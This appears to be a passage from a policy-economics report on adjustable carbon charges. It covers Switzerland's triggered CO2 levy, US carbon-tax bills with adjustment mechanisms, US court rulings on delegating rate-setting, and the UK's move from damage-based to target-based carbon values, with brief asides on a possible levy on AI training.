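For 2016 and 2018, a larger miss led to a higher rate. This is a coarse version of the proportional rule that Karp and Livernois analysed, except that the Swiss rate never falls. It stays the same if emissions are below the target.

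The next table shows the rate's six steps. For 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2016, the last column gives the range that the new rate implies.

| Rate per tonne | In force from | Year measured | Target, % of 1990 | Emissions, % of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHF 12 | 2008 | 2006 | 94 | 95.4 |
| CHF 36 | 2010 | 2008 | 86.5 | above 86.5 |
| CHF 60 | 2014 | 2012 | 79 | above 79 |
| CHF 84 | 2016 | 2014 | 76 | above 78 |
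| CHF 96 | 2018 | 2016 | 73 | above 73, at most 76 |
| CHF 120 | 2022 | 2020 | 67 | 69 |

Each increase took effect one year after the measured year ended. The rate skipped CHF 24 because emissions in 2007 met their target. It then tripled in 2010 because the law set the rate for each step rather than the size of the increase.

The last increase shows how the process works. The ordinance's original triggers ended with 2018, so it provided for no increase in 2020. In November 2020 the Federal Council added a trigger for 2022, under which the rate would rise unless emissions in 2020 were 33 per cent below the 1990 level. Only five weeks of the year remained, too little time for anyone to respond by replacing a boiler. The following summer the environment office announced a cut of 31 per cent, the same as in 2019, as Swissinfo's *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets* reported. Emissions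 from heating oil and gas had fallen by only 1 per cent in a mild year, and the office said that the pandemic measures had not affected them. The rate therefore rose from CHF 96 to CHF 120 in January 2022.

Emissions exceeded the target in six of the seven years tested, but they fell almost as fast as the target did. Between 2006 and 2020, the target fell by 27 percentage points and emissions fell by 26.4, so the gap grew from 1.4 points to 2.

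A rule that responds only to misses tends to keep missing when the target keeps tightening. In the earlier example with emissions of 100 − 2t and k at 0.25, suppose that the standard also falls by one unit each round. Emissions then settle two units above the standard, because an excess of two units adds 50 cents to the charge, which removes one unit and so only matches the fall in the standard. In general, if the standard falls by c each round, the lasting miss is c ÷ (k × b), where k is the adjustment per unit of excess and b is the response per dollar. A lasting miss also occurs if the standard stays fixed while the activity that would occur without the charge grows. A government can remove the miss by scheduling a regular increase in the charge and using misses only to correct that schedule.

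### What the levy did to heating

Heating was getting cleaner in other countries too, so falling emissions do not prove that the levy worked. *From Taxes to Transition* (Schäfer, 2026), a study from Chemnitz University of Technology, estimated what would have happened without the levy. Schäfer used the synthetic control method, which builds a substitute for a country from a weighted average of others. She started with nine rich countries whose winters are about as cold as Switzerland's, and a computer chose the weights that best matched Swiss emissions from buildings and related data before 2008. The resulting "synthetic Switzerland" is 34 per cent Luxembourg, 33 per cent Germany, 17 per cent Finland and 16 per cent Austria.

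From 2008 to 2010, Swiss emissions were on average 1.5 per cent higher than those of the synthetic country, so the levy had no visible effect at first. A lasting gap appeared only in 2014, when the rate rose from CHF 36 to CHF 60. Swiss emissions were on average 12.4 per cent lower from 2014 to 2021 and 6.5 per cent lower over the whole period from 2008, a total reduction of 12.1 million tonnes. Schäfer points out that Francescutto and Mathys (2022) also found no effect on demand before 2014.

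The timing of the estimated effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Leaving Luxembourg out changes the synthetic country noticeably, and the method did not reproduce Luxembourg's own emissions well from those of the other countries. The synthetic country also used three times as much gas per person as Switzerland did in the 1990s. Schäfer's version with 36 countries gives similar results, which provides some support, but it still includes Luxembourg. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else Switzerland did differently, including the building renovations that the levy's revenue pays for.

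Schäfer then estimated price elasticities, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one per cent. She separated increases caused by the levy from changes in the retail price.

| | Retail price, short run | Levy, short run | Retail price, long run | Levy, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating oil | 0.055 | 1.264 | 0.064 | 1.471 |
| Natural gas | 0.261 | 0.623 | 0.521 | 1.241 |

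If a litre of oil cost CHF 1, the 2014 increase would have added about 6 per cent to the price. People would then have bought 0.3 per cent less oil, judging by the first column, or nearly 8 per cent less, judging by the second.

People may well respond more to a tax than to a change in market price, since they expect the tax to last. A Swedish study that Schäfer cites found a threefold difference for transport fuel, and her figures for gas are in line with that. Her 23-fold difference for oil is harder to believe, particularly since the levy has changed only six times. Some of it probably comes from subsidies or a switch away from oil that was already under way. Still, a finance ministry predicting the response to a fixed tax could have been wrong by a factor of more than 20, which is a good argument for an adjustable rate.

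### Weather and delay

The ordinance compares one calendar year's emissions with a percentage of the 1990 figure. It does not correct for cold winters, when people burn more fuel whatever the price.

Factors other than the levy can change emissions by more than the misses that raise its rate. Emissions fell by more than five points, from 95.4 per cent of the 1990 level in 2006 to at most 90 per cent in 2007, the year before the levy began. Weather and fuel prices are more likely causes of that fall than the levy. A miss of two points in 2020 was enough to add CHF 24 to the rate.

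Random swings matter more because the rate cannot fall. Suppose emissions would be exactly on target in a normal year, and each winter is equally likely to be colder or milder than normal. The chance of at least one increase over four tests is then 15 in 16. In Switzerland, however, mild weather seems to have hidden part of the problem. Both 2006 and 2020 were mild, and the government said in 2007 that it would have expected a bigger drop in such a winter.

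Emissions can be corrected for the weather using heating degree days, which measure how cold a year was by adding up how far the outdoor temperature falls below a threshold on every heating day. If 2020 had 5 per cent fewer degree days than normal, and fuel use moved in proportion, the 2020 figure of 69 per cent would have been about 72.6 per cent in a normal year, a miss of more than five points. The corrected figure is a better measure of what people do about their heating, which the rate is supposed to respond to, even though the atmosphere receives the actual tonnes.

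Delay causes a different error. The environment office publishes each year's emissions figures in the middle of the following year, and the new rate starts the January after that, which gives households and firms about six months' notice. The rate of CHF 60 took effect in January 2014, and emissions in 2014 decided the rate for 2016. The rate of CHF 84 began in 2016, and emissions that year decided the next one. Each test came too soon because it measured only the first year's response to the latest increase. For gas, Schäfer's short-run elasticity is half the long-run one, so about half of the response was still to come when the government decided whether to raise the rate again.

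Because the rate can only rise, this can push the charge too high. It probably did little harm in Switzerland, because the targets kept tightening and emissions kept missing them. A levy with a constant target would need a longer wait between an increase and the next test.

### The ceiling

The rate reached its legal maximum at CHF 120, so the Federal Council could not raise it further without a new law. Parliament had already passed one, which would have raised the maximum to CHF 210, but voters rejected it in a referendum on 13 June 2021. It isn't clear that they were rejecting a higher levy on heating, because the same law included a surcharge on petrol and diesel and a levy on plane tickets.

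The referendum did not stop the levy from rising to CHF 120. A month after the vote, the environment office announced that emissions had missed their target. This triggered the increase under the existing rule, so no minister had to ask a hostile public for a higher tax.

After the vote, Parliament extended the old law to the end of 2024. The Federal Council supported the extension but conceded that it would not be enough to halve emissions by 2030, according to the yearbook Année Politique Suisse. The government proposed keeping the maximum at CHF 120 in the next law, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Revision des CO2-Gesetzes* (2021). Parliament passed that law in March 2024 for 2025 to 2030, and Swissinfo reported that the levy would remain at CHF 120.

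The Swiss levy has therefore been an ordinary fixed tax since January 2022, though not a Pigouvian one. The climate campaign network Klima-Allianz Schweiz, in *Bundesratsvorschlag zur Klimapolitik geht an der Realität vorbei* (2025), cites a federal estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does CHF 430 of damage, more than three times the levy.

Emissions have nevertheless continued to fall. SRF's *CO₂-Emissionen aus Brenn- und Treibstoffen sind 2025 gesunken* reports that emissions from heating fuels in 2025 were 46 per cent below the 1990 level. They have fallen by 15 points since 2020, or three points a year, compared with about two a year while the levy rate was rising. Some of the later fall may be a delayed response to earlier increases in the rate, and the environment office attributes the latest drop to more efficient buildings and renewable heating. Either way, the faster fall is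 a reason not to credit the levy with all of the earlier decline.

Switzerland's environment minister, Albert Rösti, admitted in August 2026 that the country would struggle to meet its overall climate target of halving total emissions by 2030, and he planned no further measures for the time being, according to La Télé's *Rösti juge l'objectif climatique 2030 de la Suisse probablement hors d'atteinte* (2026). No trigger remains that would raise the levy if the country misses this target.

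### Emissions trading after 2030

In September 2025 the Federal Council outlined a different system for after 2030. Companies or sectors would need a permit for every tonne they emitted, and the government would reduce the number of permits each year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss climate policy favours incentives over taxes from 2030*. Klima-Allianz says the plan would replace both the heating levy and the requirement that motor-fuel importers offset some of their emissions.

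In a trading system, unlike under the levy, the government sets total emissions and the market sets the price. It would need no triggers, because a cold winter or a slow response would raise the permit price at once.

The plan would replace the adjustable price with a fixed quantity only while permits stayed cheaper than a price ceiling. Klima-Allianz complains that the Federal Council has chosen such a ceiling for motor-fuel permits, and wants any ceiling to reflect the CHF 430 of damage, not today's levy rates. To enforce a ceiling, the government must supply extra permits, or accept a fee in their place, whenever the price would otherwise go higher. If meeting the limit required a price of CHF 200 and the ceiling were CHF 120, emitters would pay CHF 120 and exceed the limit, much as they do now.

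None of this is law. The drafts were due by the end of June 2026. In August Rösti was still preparing to put the bill out for consultation, and he said extending emissions trading to buildings and transport was one possible approach.

### Advance notice, exemptions and the maximum

For a few years, the Swiss triggers gave fairly good warning of rate changes, as Baumol and Oates had wanted. Someone choosing a boiler at the end of 2013 could see that the levy in 2018 would be between CHF 60 and CHF 120. But a boiler can last 20 years, and the schedule did not indicate the rate after 2018. A published formula, such as a set number of francs for each percentage point by which emissions exceeded the target, would have made the rate in any one year less certain but would have continued to apply after 2018.

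The rate also changed abruptly at each threshold. If emissions in 2016 were 76 per cent of their 1990 level, the rate would be CHF 96, but if they were slightly higher, it would be CHF 120. No household could affect which rate applied. If only a few companies paid a levy, however, each might find it worth delaying some activity until after the test year.

Exemptions also weakened the levy. From the beginning, businesses could avoid it by accepting a binding cap on their emissions, and about 600 had already agreed to caps by 2007. Under the rules for 2025, they have to commit to cuts averaging at least 2.25 per cent a year, down from 2.5 per cent, according to Enerdata. The Swiss government reported that another 93 industrial and district-heating sites were exempt in 2025 because they belonged to the Swiss emissions trading system.

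Such exemptions are usually meant to prevent leakage, in which the taxed activity moves somewhere the tax doesn't apply. Cement production, for example, can move abroad more easily than home heating. But exemptions also mean the charge is no longer uniform, so the cuts cost more in total than they need to. A factory that can meet its cap for CHF 30 a tonne has no reason to cut further, even if its neighbours are spending CHF 120 to avoid their last tonne.

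Exemptions also make the levy's rate depend partly on emissions from firms that do not pay it. The ordinance's triggers refer to all emissions from heating fuels, including those of exempt firms. If those firms produced 30 per cent of emissions and made no cuts, everyone else would have to cut by 10 per cent to bring the total down by 7 per cent. If they fell short, households would pay a higher rate partly because the exempt firms had made no cuts.

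The legal maximum had a good democratic justification because it let Parliament delegate the adjustments without giving the cabinet unlimited power to tax. But the law had no procedure for what to do once the rate reached the maximum, so the levy stopped responding to emissions just after they had missed their target again. Reaching the maximum could, for example, have triggered an automatic vote in Parliament or a stricter rule of another kind.

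## American carbon-tax bills with built-in adjustment, and who may change a rate

Members of the US Congress have put rules like Switzerland's into several carbon-tax bills, but none has become law. Harris and Pizer (2020), in *Using Taxes to Meet an Emission Target*, count eight carbon-pricing bills introduced in 2019. Seven were taxes, and four of those would have raised the rate faster if cumulative emissions exceeded a target.

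These rules address a weakness of any fixed carbon tax, which sets the price of emitting a tonne but leaves the people who pay it to decide how many tonnes to emit. *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)*, a brief from the Environmental Defense Fund and Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, cites 11 economic models of the same tax, which started at $25 a tonne in 2020 and rose by 5 per cent a year. The predicted cut in American emissions over the decade ranged from 13 to 35 per cent.

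*Mechanisms to Reduce Emissions Uncertainty under a Carbon Tax* (Hafstead and Williams, 2018) models a tax of $44 rising by 5 per cent a year. Its range for total emissions up to 2050 extends 24 per cent either side of the expected figure. Most of that uncertainty comes from how strongly people respond to the price, and Schäfer's Swiss estimates for heating oil also differ on this.

A cap with tradable permits would fix the quantity of emissions, but Hafstead and Williams judged a federal one politically unviable at the time. Environmental groups wanted some assurance that a tax would meet its targets. Gilbert Metcalf, an economist at Tufts University, had suggested a compromise in 2009. His tax would normally rise by 4 per cent a year above inflation, but by 10 per cent a year while cumulative emissions exceeded their benchmark.

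### Two bills

The Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act and the MARKET CHOICE Act both use this idea. Figures for the first come from *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 118th Congress* (2024), a survey by the climate policy think tank C2ES, and from *Energy Innovation Act Q&A*, by Citizens' Climate Lobby, which supports the bill. Figures for the second come from the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Modernizing America with Rebuilding to Kickstart the Economy of the Twenty-first Century* (2025).

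| | Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, 2023 version | MARKET CHOICE Act, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate per tonne | $15 | $40, in 2027 |
| Normal yearly rise | $10 | 5% plus inflation |
| Benchmark | Yearly targets from 2025, reaching a 100% net cut by 2050 | Total emissions since the start of 2027 |
| Frequency of the test | Every year | Every two years |
| If emissions miss the benchmark | The rate rises by $15 instead of $10 | The rate rises by an extra $4 |

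The first bill's targets have become stricter over time. A chart in the papers of the City of Los Altos, California, shows that the 2019 version required emissions cuts of 5 percentage points a year from 2025 to 2034 and 2.5 points a year from 2035 to 2050, for a total of 90 per cent. Under the 2023 version, the charge would rise by $100 over ten years if emissions met every target and by $150 if they missed every one.

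The MARKET CHOICE Act sets benchmarks for cumulative emissions of 9.4 billion tonnes by the end of 2028, 18.3 billion by the end of 2030 and 47.1 billion by the end of 2037. The Treasury would first compare emissions with the benchmark by March 2029, and any extra rise would start in January 2030. With no inflation, the rate in 2030 would be about $46 if emissions had met the benchmark and $50 if they had not. Each extra $4 stays in the rate and grows with it, so if emissions missed every benchmark up to 2036, the rate in 2038 would be about $93 instead of $68.

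Unlike the Swiss triggers, the bill counts only emissions from sources that pay the tax.

The bill states the normal rise as "5 percentage points", which makes little sense for a rate in dollars. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that favours the bill, reads it as 5 per cent. The bill also requires a test for 2038, but its list of benchmarks stops at 2037. Only Congress can correct such drafting errors when a law sets the rate by formula.

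### Choosing what to measure and how to respond

*Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax through a Tax Adjustment Mechanism* (Hafstead, Metcalf and Williams, 2017) works through the choices a legislature has to make when it writes a rule for adjusting the tax.

An adjustment rule can compare emissions with a yearly or a cumulative benchmark. Carbon dioxide does damage by building up in the atmosphere, so the total over many years reflects the harm better than any single year's figure. A cumulative benchmark also stops one cold winter from moving the rate very much. Whether this smoothing helps depends on how long a surprise lasts. The effects of weather and recessions are temporary, so changing the rate in response to them is unnecessary. A new technology may change emissions permanently, in which case averaging over several years only delays the response.

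In simulations by Resources for the Future, a cumulative benchmark reduced uncertainty more than a yearly one or a two- to three-year average. Raising the tax rate when emissions missed either a yearly or a cumulative target could most improve the chance of meeting the final goal.

Cumulative benchmarks, however, can make the charge swing above and below the level needed to meet the standard. In the earlier example, with emissions of 100 − 2t and a standard of 60, adding 25 cents for each unit of excess in the latest round brought the charge smoothly toward $20. If the government instead adds 25 cents each round for each unit of excess accumulated since the start, the charge goes from $0 to $10, $25, $37.50 and $41.25, then falls back through $20 to about zero before rising again.

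Some overshooting is intended, because emissions have to stay below 60 for a while to make up for the early excess. But if the rate could only rise, it would remain at $41.25, more than twice what the standard requires. One rule that Harris and Pizer test avoids this problem with two schedules of rates. The government uses the higher one only while total emissions exceed their benchmark.

Hafstead and colleagues advise against measuring emissions against the level they would have reached without the tax. Nobody can observe that level, even afterwards. A target set as an absolute limit, or as a percentage of a past year's emissions, avoids this problem.

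The benchmark also has to match the path emissions are likely to take under the tax. Emissions are unlikely to fall in a straight line under a rising tax, though politicians like to draw one from today's level to a distant goal. Resources for the Future found that benchmarks based on modelled emissions always worked better than straight lines, which could sometimes add to costs without reducing uncertainty.

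Hafstead and colleagues would apply the adjustment rule for at least 10 to 15 years, so that it overlaps with America's international commitments to cut emissions, but they find it hard to imagine credible targets more than 35 to 40 years ahead. They prefer small, frequent changes to the rate. A government that adjusts the rate half as often has to make each change about twice as large, and Congress is more likely to cancel large changes. Emissions can be checked against the target about once a year at most, because the data arrive slowly. They consider a check every two years reasonable and every ten years too slow.

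Harris and Pizer explain why a government has to be more patient with a tax than with a permit market. A firm that can save permits for later use cares what they will be worth years from now, so news about the future changes today's permit price. Emissions under a tax mostly reflect today's rate, so the government has to change the rate, wait to see what happens and then perhaps change it again.

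The response can come in fixed steps, as in both bills, or follow a formula. Hafstead and colleagues give this example, in which E is measured emissions, T is the target and α is a number that the legislature chooses:

percentage change in the rate = α × (E − T) ÷ T, up to a maximum of 100%

(The printed formula has "max" where a limit of 100 per cent requires "min".) With α at 10, emissions 3 per cent above the target raise the rate by 30 per cent. This avoids the Swiss problem, where a tiny difference in emissions could lead to very different rates. But if a 1 per cent rise in the rate cuts yearly emissions by η per cent, each adjustment multiplies a small percentage gap between emissions and the target by about 1 − αη. With α at 10, the rate settles only if η is below 0.2, so the legislature still needs a rough idea of how people will respond.

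Hafstead and colleagues saw no particular reason to allow only increases in the tax rate. In later simulations, a rate that could also fall saved money when emissions were lower than expected, and it narrowed the range of outcomes. If the original tax was already likely to meet the target, allowing reductions barely changed that likelihood. But if the tax was likely to miss, allowing reductions made success even less likely and saved little. Both American bills allow only increases, which suits legislators who care mainly about meeting the target.

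### How much adjustment achieves

Resources for the Future reports a simulation of the 2018 version of the MARKET CHOICE Act, which would have raised the rate by an extra $2 every two years if cumulative emissions missed their benchmark. In the model, the growth rate, emissions per dollar of output and the response to the tax were all uncertain.

| Effect of the $2 adjustment | |
|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the cumulative target | Rises from 54% to 72% |
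| Standard deviation of total emissions | Falls by 17% |
| Expected total emissions | Fall by 1% |
| Total emissions in a very bad case (97.5th percentile) | Fall by about 3% |
| Added cost per tonne of emissions avoided | About $1 |

This is a good return for a dollar a tonne, but the chance of missing the target is still more than one in four. The 2025 bill's $4 step would presumably reduce that chance further, though its starting rate and benchmarks also differ. Greater certainty can cost much more. In preliminary 2018 results, Hafstead and Williams found that adjustment added 5 to 80 per cent to the policy's cost, depending on the design and how certainty was defined.

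Some of the rankings are also fragile. One-off changes in the rate ranked above changes in its yearly growth in the 2018 results, but the later brief reverses that order. The brief concludes more firmly that the original rates matter, because small adjustments are unlikely to make up the difference if those rates are far too low for the target.

Harris and Pizer reach a similar conclusion from 10,000 simulated futures up to 2050. Without a tax, emissions exceeded the target in every simulation. By one method of valuation, a tax that rose on a fixed schedule was worth $34 billion a year more than doing nothing. A permit market with a minimum and a maximum price was worth another $3 billion a year, so nearly all the benefit came from having a well-chosen tax in the first place. Simple adjustable taxes closed between 37 and 96 per cent of the gap between the fixed tax and the permit market,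 depending on the rule and the method of valuation.

That comparison probably understates the value of adjustment. The 10,000 futures differ in economic growth and in emissions per dollar of output, but a given percentage cut in emissions costs the same in all of them, and Harris and Pizer used that known cost to calculate the fixed tax's starting rate. In Hafstead and Williams's model, however, the largest uncertainty is how much emissions respond to the price. A government setting a levy on AI training would have no reliable estimate of the response, so it could not choose its first rate as well. It would gain more from adjusting the rate, but might need much larger steps than $2 or $4.

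### What firms do before the rate changes

Firms that know the adjustment rule can predict the next tax increase. Hafstead and colleagues expect this to help, because firms that see emissions running above the benchmark have a reason to invest in cleaner equipment before the rate rises. Simple models in which emissions depend only on the current tax omit this effect, so they may understate how well adjustment works.

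Uncertainty about the rate can have the opposite effect. Suppose a factory will close in ten years and can spend $450 on equipment that cuts its emissions by a tonne a year until then. The tax is $40 a tonne this year, and interest is zero. Whether the factory buys the equipment depends on the tax rate it expects over the other nine years.

| Rate for the remaining nine years | Gain from investing now | Gain from waiting a year | Decision |
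|---|---|---|---|
| $40 for certain | −$50 | $0 | Never invests |
| $50 for certain | $40 | $0 | Invests now |
| $40 or $60, equally likely | $40 on average | $45 on average | Waits |

If the factory knows the rate will rise, the equipment is worth buying now. If the increase is uncertain but the same on average, the factory can wait a year and buy only if the rate turns out to be $60. It gives up one year's saving but avoids a purchase it would regret at $40. A published formula with small steps is therefore better than an occasional large surprise, even if both lead to the same average rate.

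Firms can also move emissions from next year into this one to avoid a rate increase, which costs them money without reducing total emissions. Hafstead and colleagues think that, for carbon, this shifting matters less than long-lived investment. That could be different for a levy on computing, since an AI company might bring a training run forward by a few months more easily than a steelworks could bring forward a year's production.

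### Who may change the rate

Under the MARKET CHOICE Act, officials would add up emissions and compare the total with a number in the law, without deciding whether a higher rate was a good idea. American tax law already contains automatic changes of this kind. Tax brackets move with inflation, for instance, and the interest rate on unpaid tax follows the market rate on government debt.

The alternative is to let an agency choose the rate, which would allow it to respond to events that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. In 2017, Hafstead and colleagues were unsure whether Congress could hand over that power and doubted that it would want to. They mention a compromise in which the President recommends a change and Congress votes for or against it.

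The Supreme Court's basic test for whether Congress may delegate such a power comes from a case about an adjustable levy. The Tariff Act of 1922 let the President raise or lower an import duty by up to half to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. The President used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

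In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied that test to a charge that changes every quarter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the fund and usually pass the cost on to customers. The FCC sets that percentage each quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from those services. The rate passed 36 per cent in 2025.

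Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that this was a tax and that Congress could not delegate it without setting a rate or a maximum amount. The Court disagreed by six votes to three and refused to apply a stricter test to taxes than to other delegated powers. The law requires the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" for the programmes it describes, and the majority read that word as forbidding the agency to collect too little or too much. The group also objected that a private company prepares the forecasts behind the rate, but the Court accepted this because the FCC makes the final decision.

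The ruling settles much of the doubt Hafstead and colleagues had in 2017. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably tell an agency to charge whatever rate would bring a measured quantity to a stated target, because the target would limit how high or low the agency could set the rate. An outside body could make the measurements if the agency remained in charge.

The comparison is not exact, however, because the FCC's charge has to match the cost of a set of programmes, which limits the money it can raise. Without such a limit, the rate and revenue of a levy tied to behaviour could keep growing if companies hardly respond, and a court might see that as a broader power than the FCC's.

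In February 2026 the Court decided *Learning Resources v. Trump*, about tariffs that the President had imposed on goods from most of the world and changed repeatedly. He had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. The Court held, again by six to three, that the power to regulate imports did not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for a power of great economic importance. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough.

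After the decision, Congress can still delegate the power to set tariffs, and other laws do so explicitly and with limits. The Trade Act of 1974, for example, lets the President impose an import surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days to deal with a balance-of-payments problem.

The tariff ruling means that Congress would almost certainly have to create an adjustable AI levy explicitly. A President could not safely base one on a general power to regulate technology or respond to an emergency. The FCC ruling suggests that an agency could then recalculate the rate as often as the data allowed.

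Congress could also put the target and the adjustment formula in the law and leave an agency to define the measurements. That would suit a technology whose methods change quickly, although redefining what counts as training could change the rate as much as a new formula would. The three dissenters in the FCC case wanted firmer limits on the amount an agency could raise. A maximum rate would make the levy easier to defend in court, but if the maximum were too low, the levy would stop adjusting, as Switzerland's did at CHF 120.

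## Britain's switch from damage-based to target-based carbon values

When a British government department decides whether to build a road or refit a hospital, it puts a money value on the carbon dioxide the project would add or save. Until 2009, officials based that value on estimates of the damage each tonne causes. Since then, they have based it on the cost of meeting the country's legal emissions targets. Economists still disagree about whether starting from a target avoids the problem of valuing the damage or only hides it.

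The UK government uses this value in cost-benefit calculations, but nobody pays it. Its *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) describes the value as "not a policy instrument in itself". If a new road would increase emissions, the calculation includes the value of those emissions as a cost of the road, but drivers pay nothing extra. Power stations and factories do pay for emission permits, at a market price. The North Sea regulator, NSTA, warns oil and gas companies that the official values are not forecasts of that price.

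### Valuing the damage

The social cost of carbon is the money value today of all the harm that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do while it stays in the atmosphere. A Pigouvian carbon tax would have to equal this marginal damage. In 2002 government economists suggested £70 per tonne of carbon, within a range of £35 to £140. That is about £19 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of the gas. In a 2004 parliamentary answer, recorded in Hansard's *Energy Efficiency*, a minister applied the £70 to planned savings of 12.1 million tonnes of carbon a year, which makes them worth nearly £850 million a year.

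The environment department replaced this figure in 2007 with one from the Stern Review, a government study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern. Price, Thornton and Nelson (2007), in *The Social Cost Of Carbon And The Shadow Price Of Carbon*, set the value at £25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, rising by 2 per cent a year above inflation. They allowed a range from 10 per cent below that to 20 per cent above, partly because a wider range had made decisions harder. The evidence was much less precise. As DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) pointed out, damage estimates ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon, or about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide. (DECC was the Department of Energy and Climate Change.)

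The £25 also depended on a guess about how much other countries would emit, because in Stern's model an extra tonne does more harm in a hotter world. Price and colleagues assumed that greenhouse gases would level off at 550 parts per million (ppm). On that path, a tonne emitted in 2008 did £26 of damage, compared with about £74 if the world carried on as before.

A country that expects the world to meet a stricter target should use a lower damage value, because each extra tonne does less damage when there is less warming. But a stricter target requires more expensive cuts, which departments would reject at the lower value. The Climate Change Act had just committed Britain to cutting its emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050, and there was no guarantee that the damage-based value was high enough to achieve this.

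### Reading a value off the target

DECC based its carbon values on the marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet the target. Officials forecast emissions without new measures and subtract the target to find the gap they need to close. They then rank the available measures by cost per tonne and add up the emissions saved, starting with the cheapest measure, until they have closed the gap. The value of carbon is the cost per tonne of the last measure they need.

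Suppose the gap is 38 million tonnes a year and there are four measures, with these invented figures:

| Measure | Cost per tonne | Saving (million tonnes) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loft insulation | −£30 | 10 | 10 |
| More efficient lorries | £20 | 15 | 25 |
| Heat pumps | £60 | 15 | 40 |
| Electric vans | £150 | 20 | 60 |

Insulation has a negative cost because it saves more in fuel than it costs to install. Insulation and lorries together save 25 million tonnes, and heat pumps save the other 13 million. The value of carbon is therefore £60 a tonne.

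Suppose a department wants to build a road that would add 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year. To stay within the target, the country has to cut that much somewhere else, and the cheapest option left is more heat pumps at £60 a tonne. The road's carbon cost is £6 million a year, so it is worth building only if its other benefits minus its other costs exceed that amount.

The value can change a lot when a forecast turns out to be wrong. If the lorries save only 5 million tonnes, the first three measures save 30 million in total, so the country also needs some electric vans. The value then jumps to £150, although neither the target nor the harm from carbon has changed.

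DECC met the same problem in 2009. It forecast that homes, transport, farms and other sources outside the European emissions trading system would emit 352.9 million tonnes in 2020, which was 42.5 million more than the 310.4 million European law allowed. DECC ranked the measures for cutting emissions in six ways and got values of £33, £49, £92 and, three times, £63 a tonne. The value rose from £49 to £63 when DECC left out 4 million tonnes of savings from better driving and other travel habits. Separately, it fell from £63 to £33 when DECC assumed that the government would stop people from driving more as cars became cheaper to run. DECC settled on £60, with a range of £30 to £90.

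Officials had given up pricing carbon by its damage, but part of the ranking still priced air pollution that way, presumably because smoke does its harm nearby and soon. Burning wood to heat inner-city homes saves carbon but pollutes the air, and officials put that harm at up to 30p per kilowatt-hour, far more than the carbon saving was worth.

DECC used a different value for sources inside the trading system. The system capped their total emissions, so a saving in Britain freed a permit for someone else to use. DECC valued such savings at the expected permit price, £25 in 2020. It assumed that a single world carbon market would exist from 2030, and used one value for all emissions from that year.

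### The 2021 revision

In 2019 Britain replaced the 80 per cent target with net zero emissions by 2050, and two years later the government revised its carbon values. Officials based the new values on the global economic models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), instead of ranking British measures as they had before. They took the median carbon price in 2040, £326, from scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C, and assumed that the value rises by 1.5 per cent a year both before and after 2040.

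| Year of emission | Damage-based value (2007 method) | Target-based value (2009) | Target-based value (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £34 | £60 (£30–£90) | £241 (£120–£361) |
| 2030 | £42 | £70 (£35–£105) | £280 (£140–£420) |
| 2050 | £62 | £200 (£100–£300) | £378 (£189–£568) |

The first two columns of values are in 2009 prices and the last is in 2020 prices. The £60 applies to sources outside the trading system. The damage-based values for 2030 and 2050 come from continuing the old 2 per cent rise.

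For 2026 the schedule gives £264 a tonne, with a range of £132 to £396. The range is 50 per cent either way, a convention kept from 2009, and the models' estimates differ by more than that. The 2040 price from the government's own model was £576. The median of the IPCC's models for 2030 was £163, but officials chose a flatter path with a higher starting point because Britain's targets require early cuts. After adjusting for inflation, the official value for 2030 roughly tripled because of a stricter target and a new method, not new evidence that carbon does more damage.

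The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) confirms that the government still bases its carbon values on abatement costs, partly because damage estimates are so uncertain. The government promised in 2021 to review the values every five years, so a review is due in 2026.

### The dispute over damage estimates

In *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*, Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) propose that governments set actual carbon prices in a similar way. A fact sheet from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, where Kaufman works, says that damage estimates range from below $0 to more than $2,000 a tonne, which is little help in choosing a rate. Kaufman told State of the Planet (2020), Columbia's climate news site, that climate risks are "far too complex for credible comprehensive damage estimates". He and his colleagues suggest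 that policymakers choose a path to net zero by weighing the risks of more warming against the cost of faster cuts, then estimate the price needed over the next few years. For the United States to reach net zero in 2050, the estimated price was $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030.

Nicholas Stern, whose review had supplied Britain's damage-based value, now also prefers to start from a target. In *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (2022), Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues argue that the usual models leave out the worst possibilities, such as mass migration or thawing permafrost that speeds up warming, which scientists do not understand well enough to give probabilities. The models also discount the future heavily. At 3 per cent a year, it is worth spending only $5.20 today to prevent $100 of damage in a century, and at 7 per cent about 10 cents. As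 a result, 3.5 to 4°C of warming is optimal in the standard models. Governments knew this when they agreed to limit warming to between 1.5 and 2°C. Stern and colleagues think those governments had judged the risks beyond that unacceptable and avoiding them affordable.

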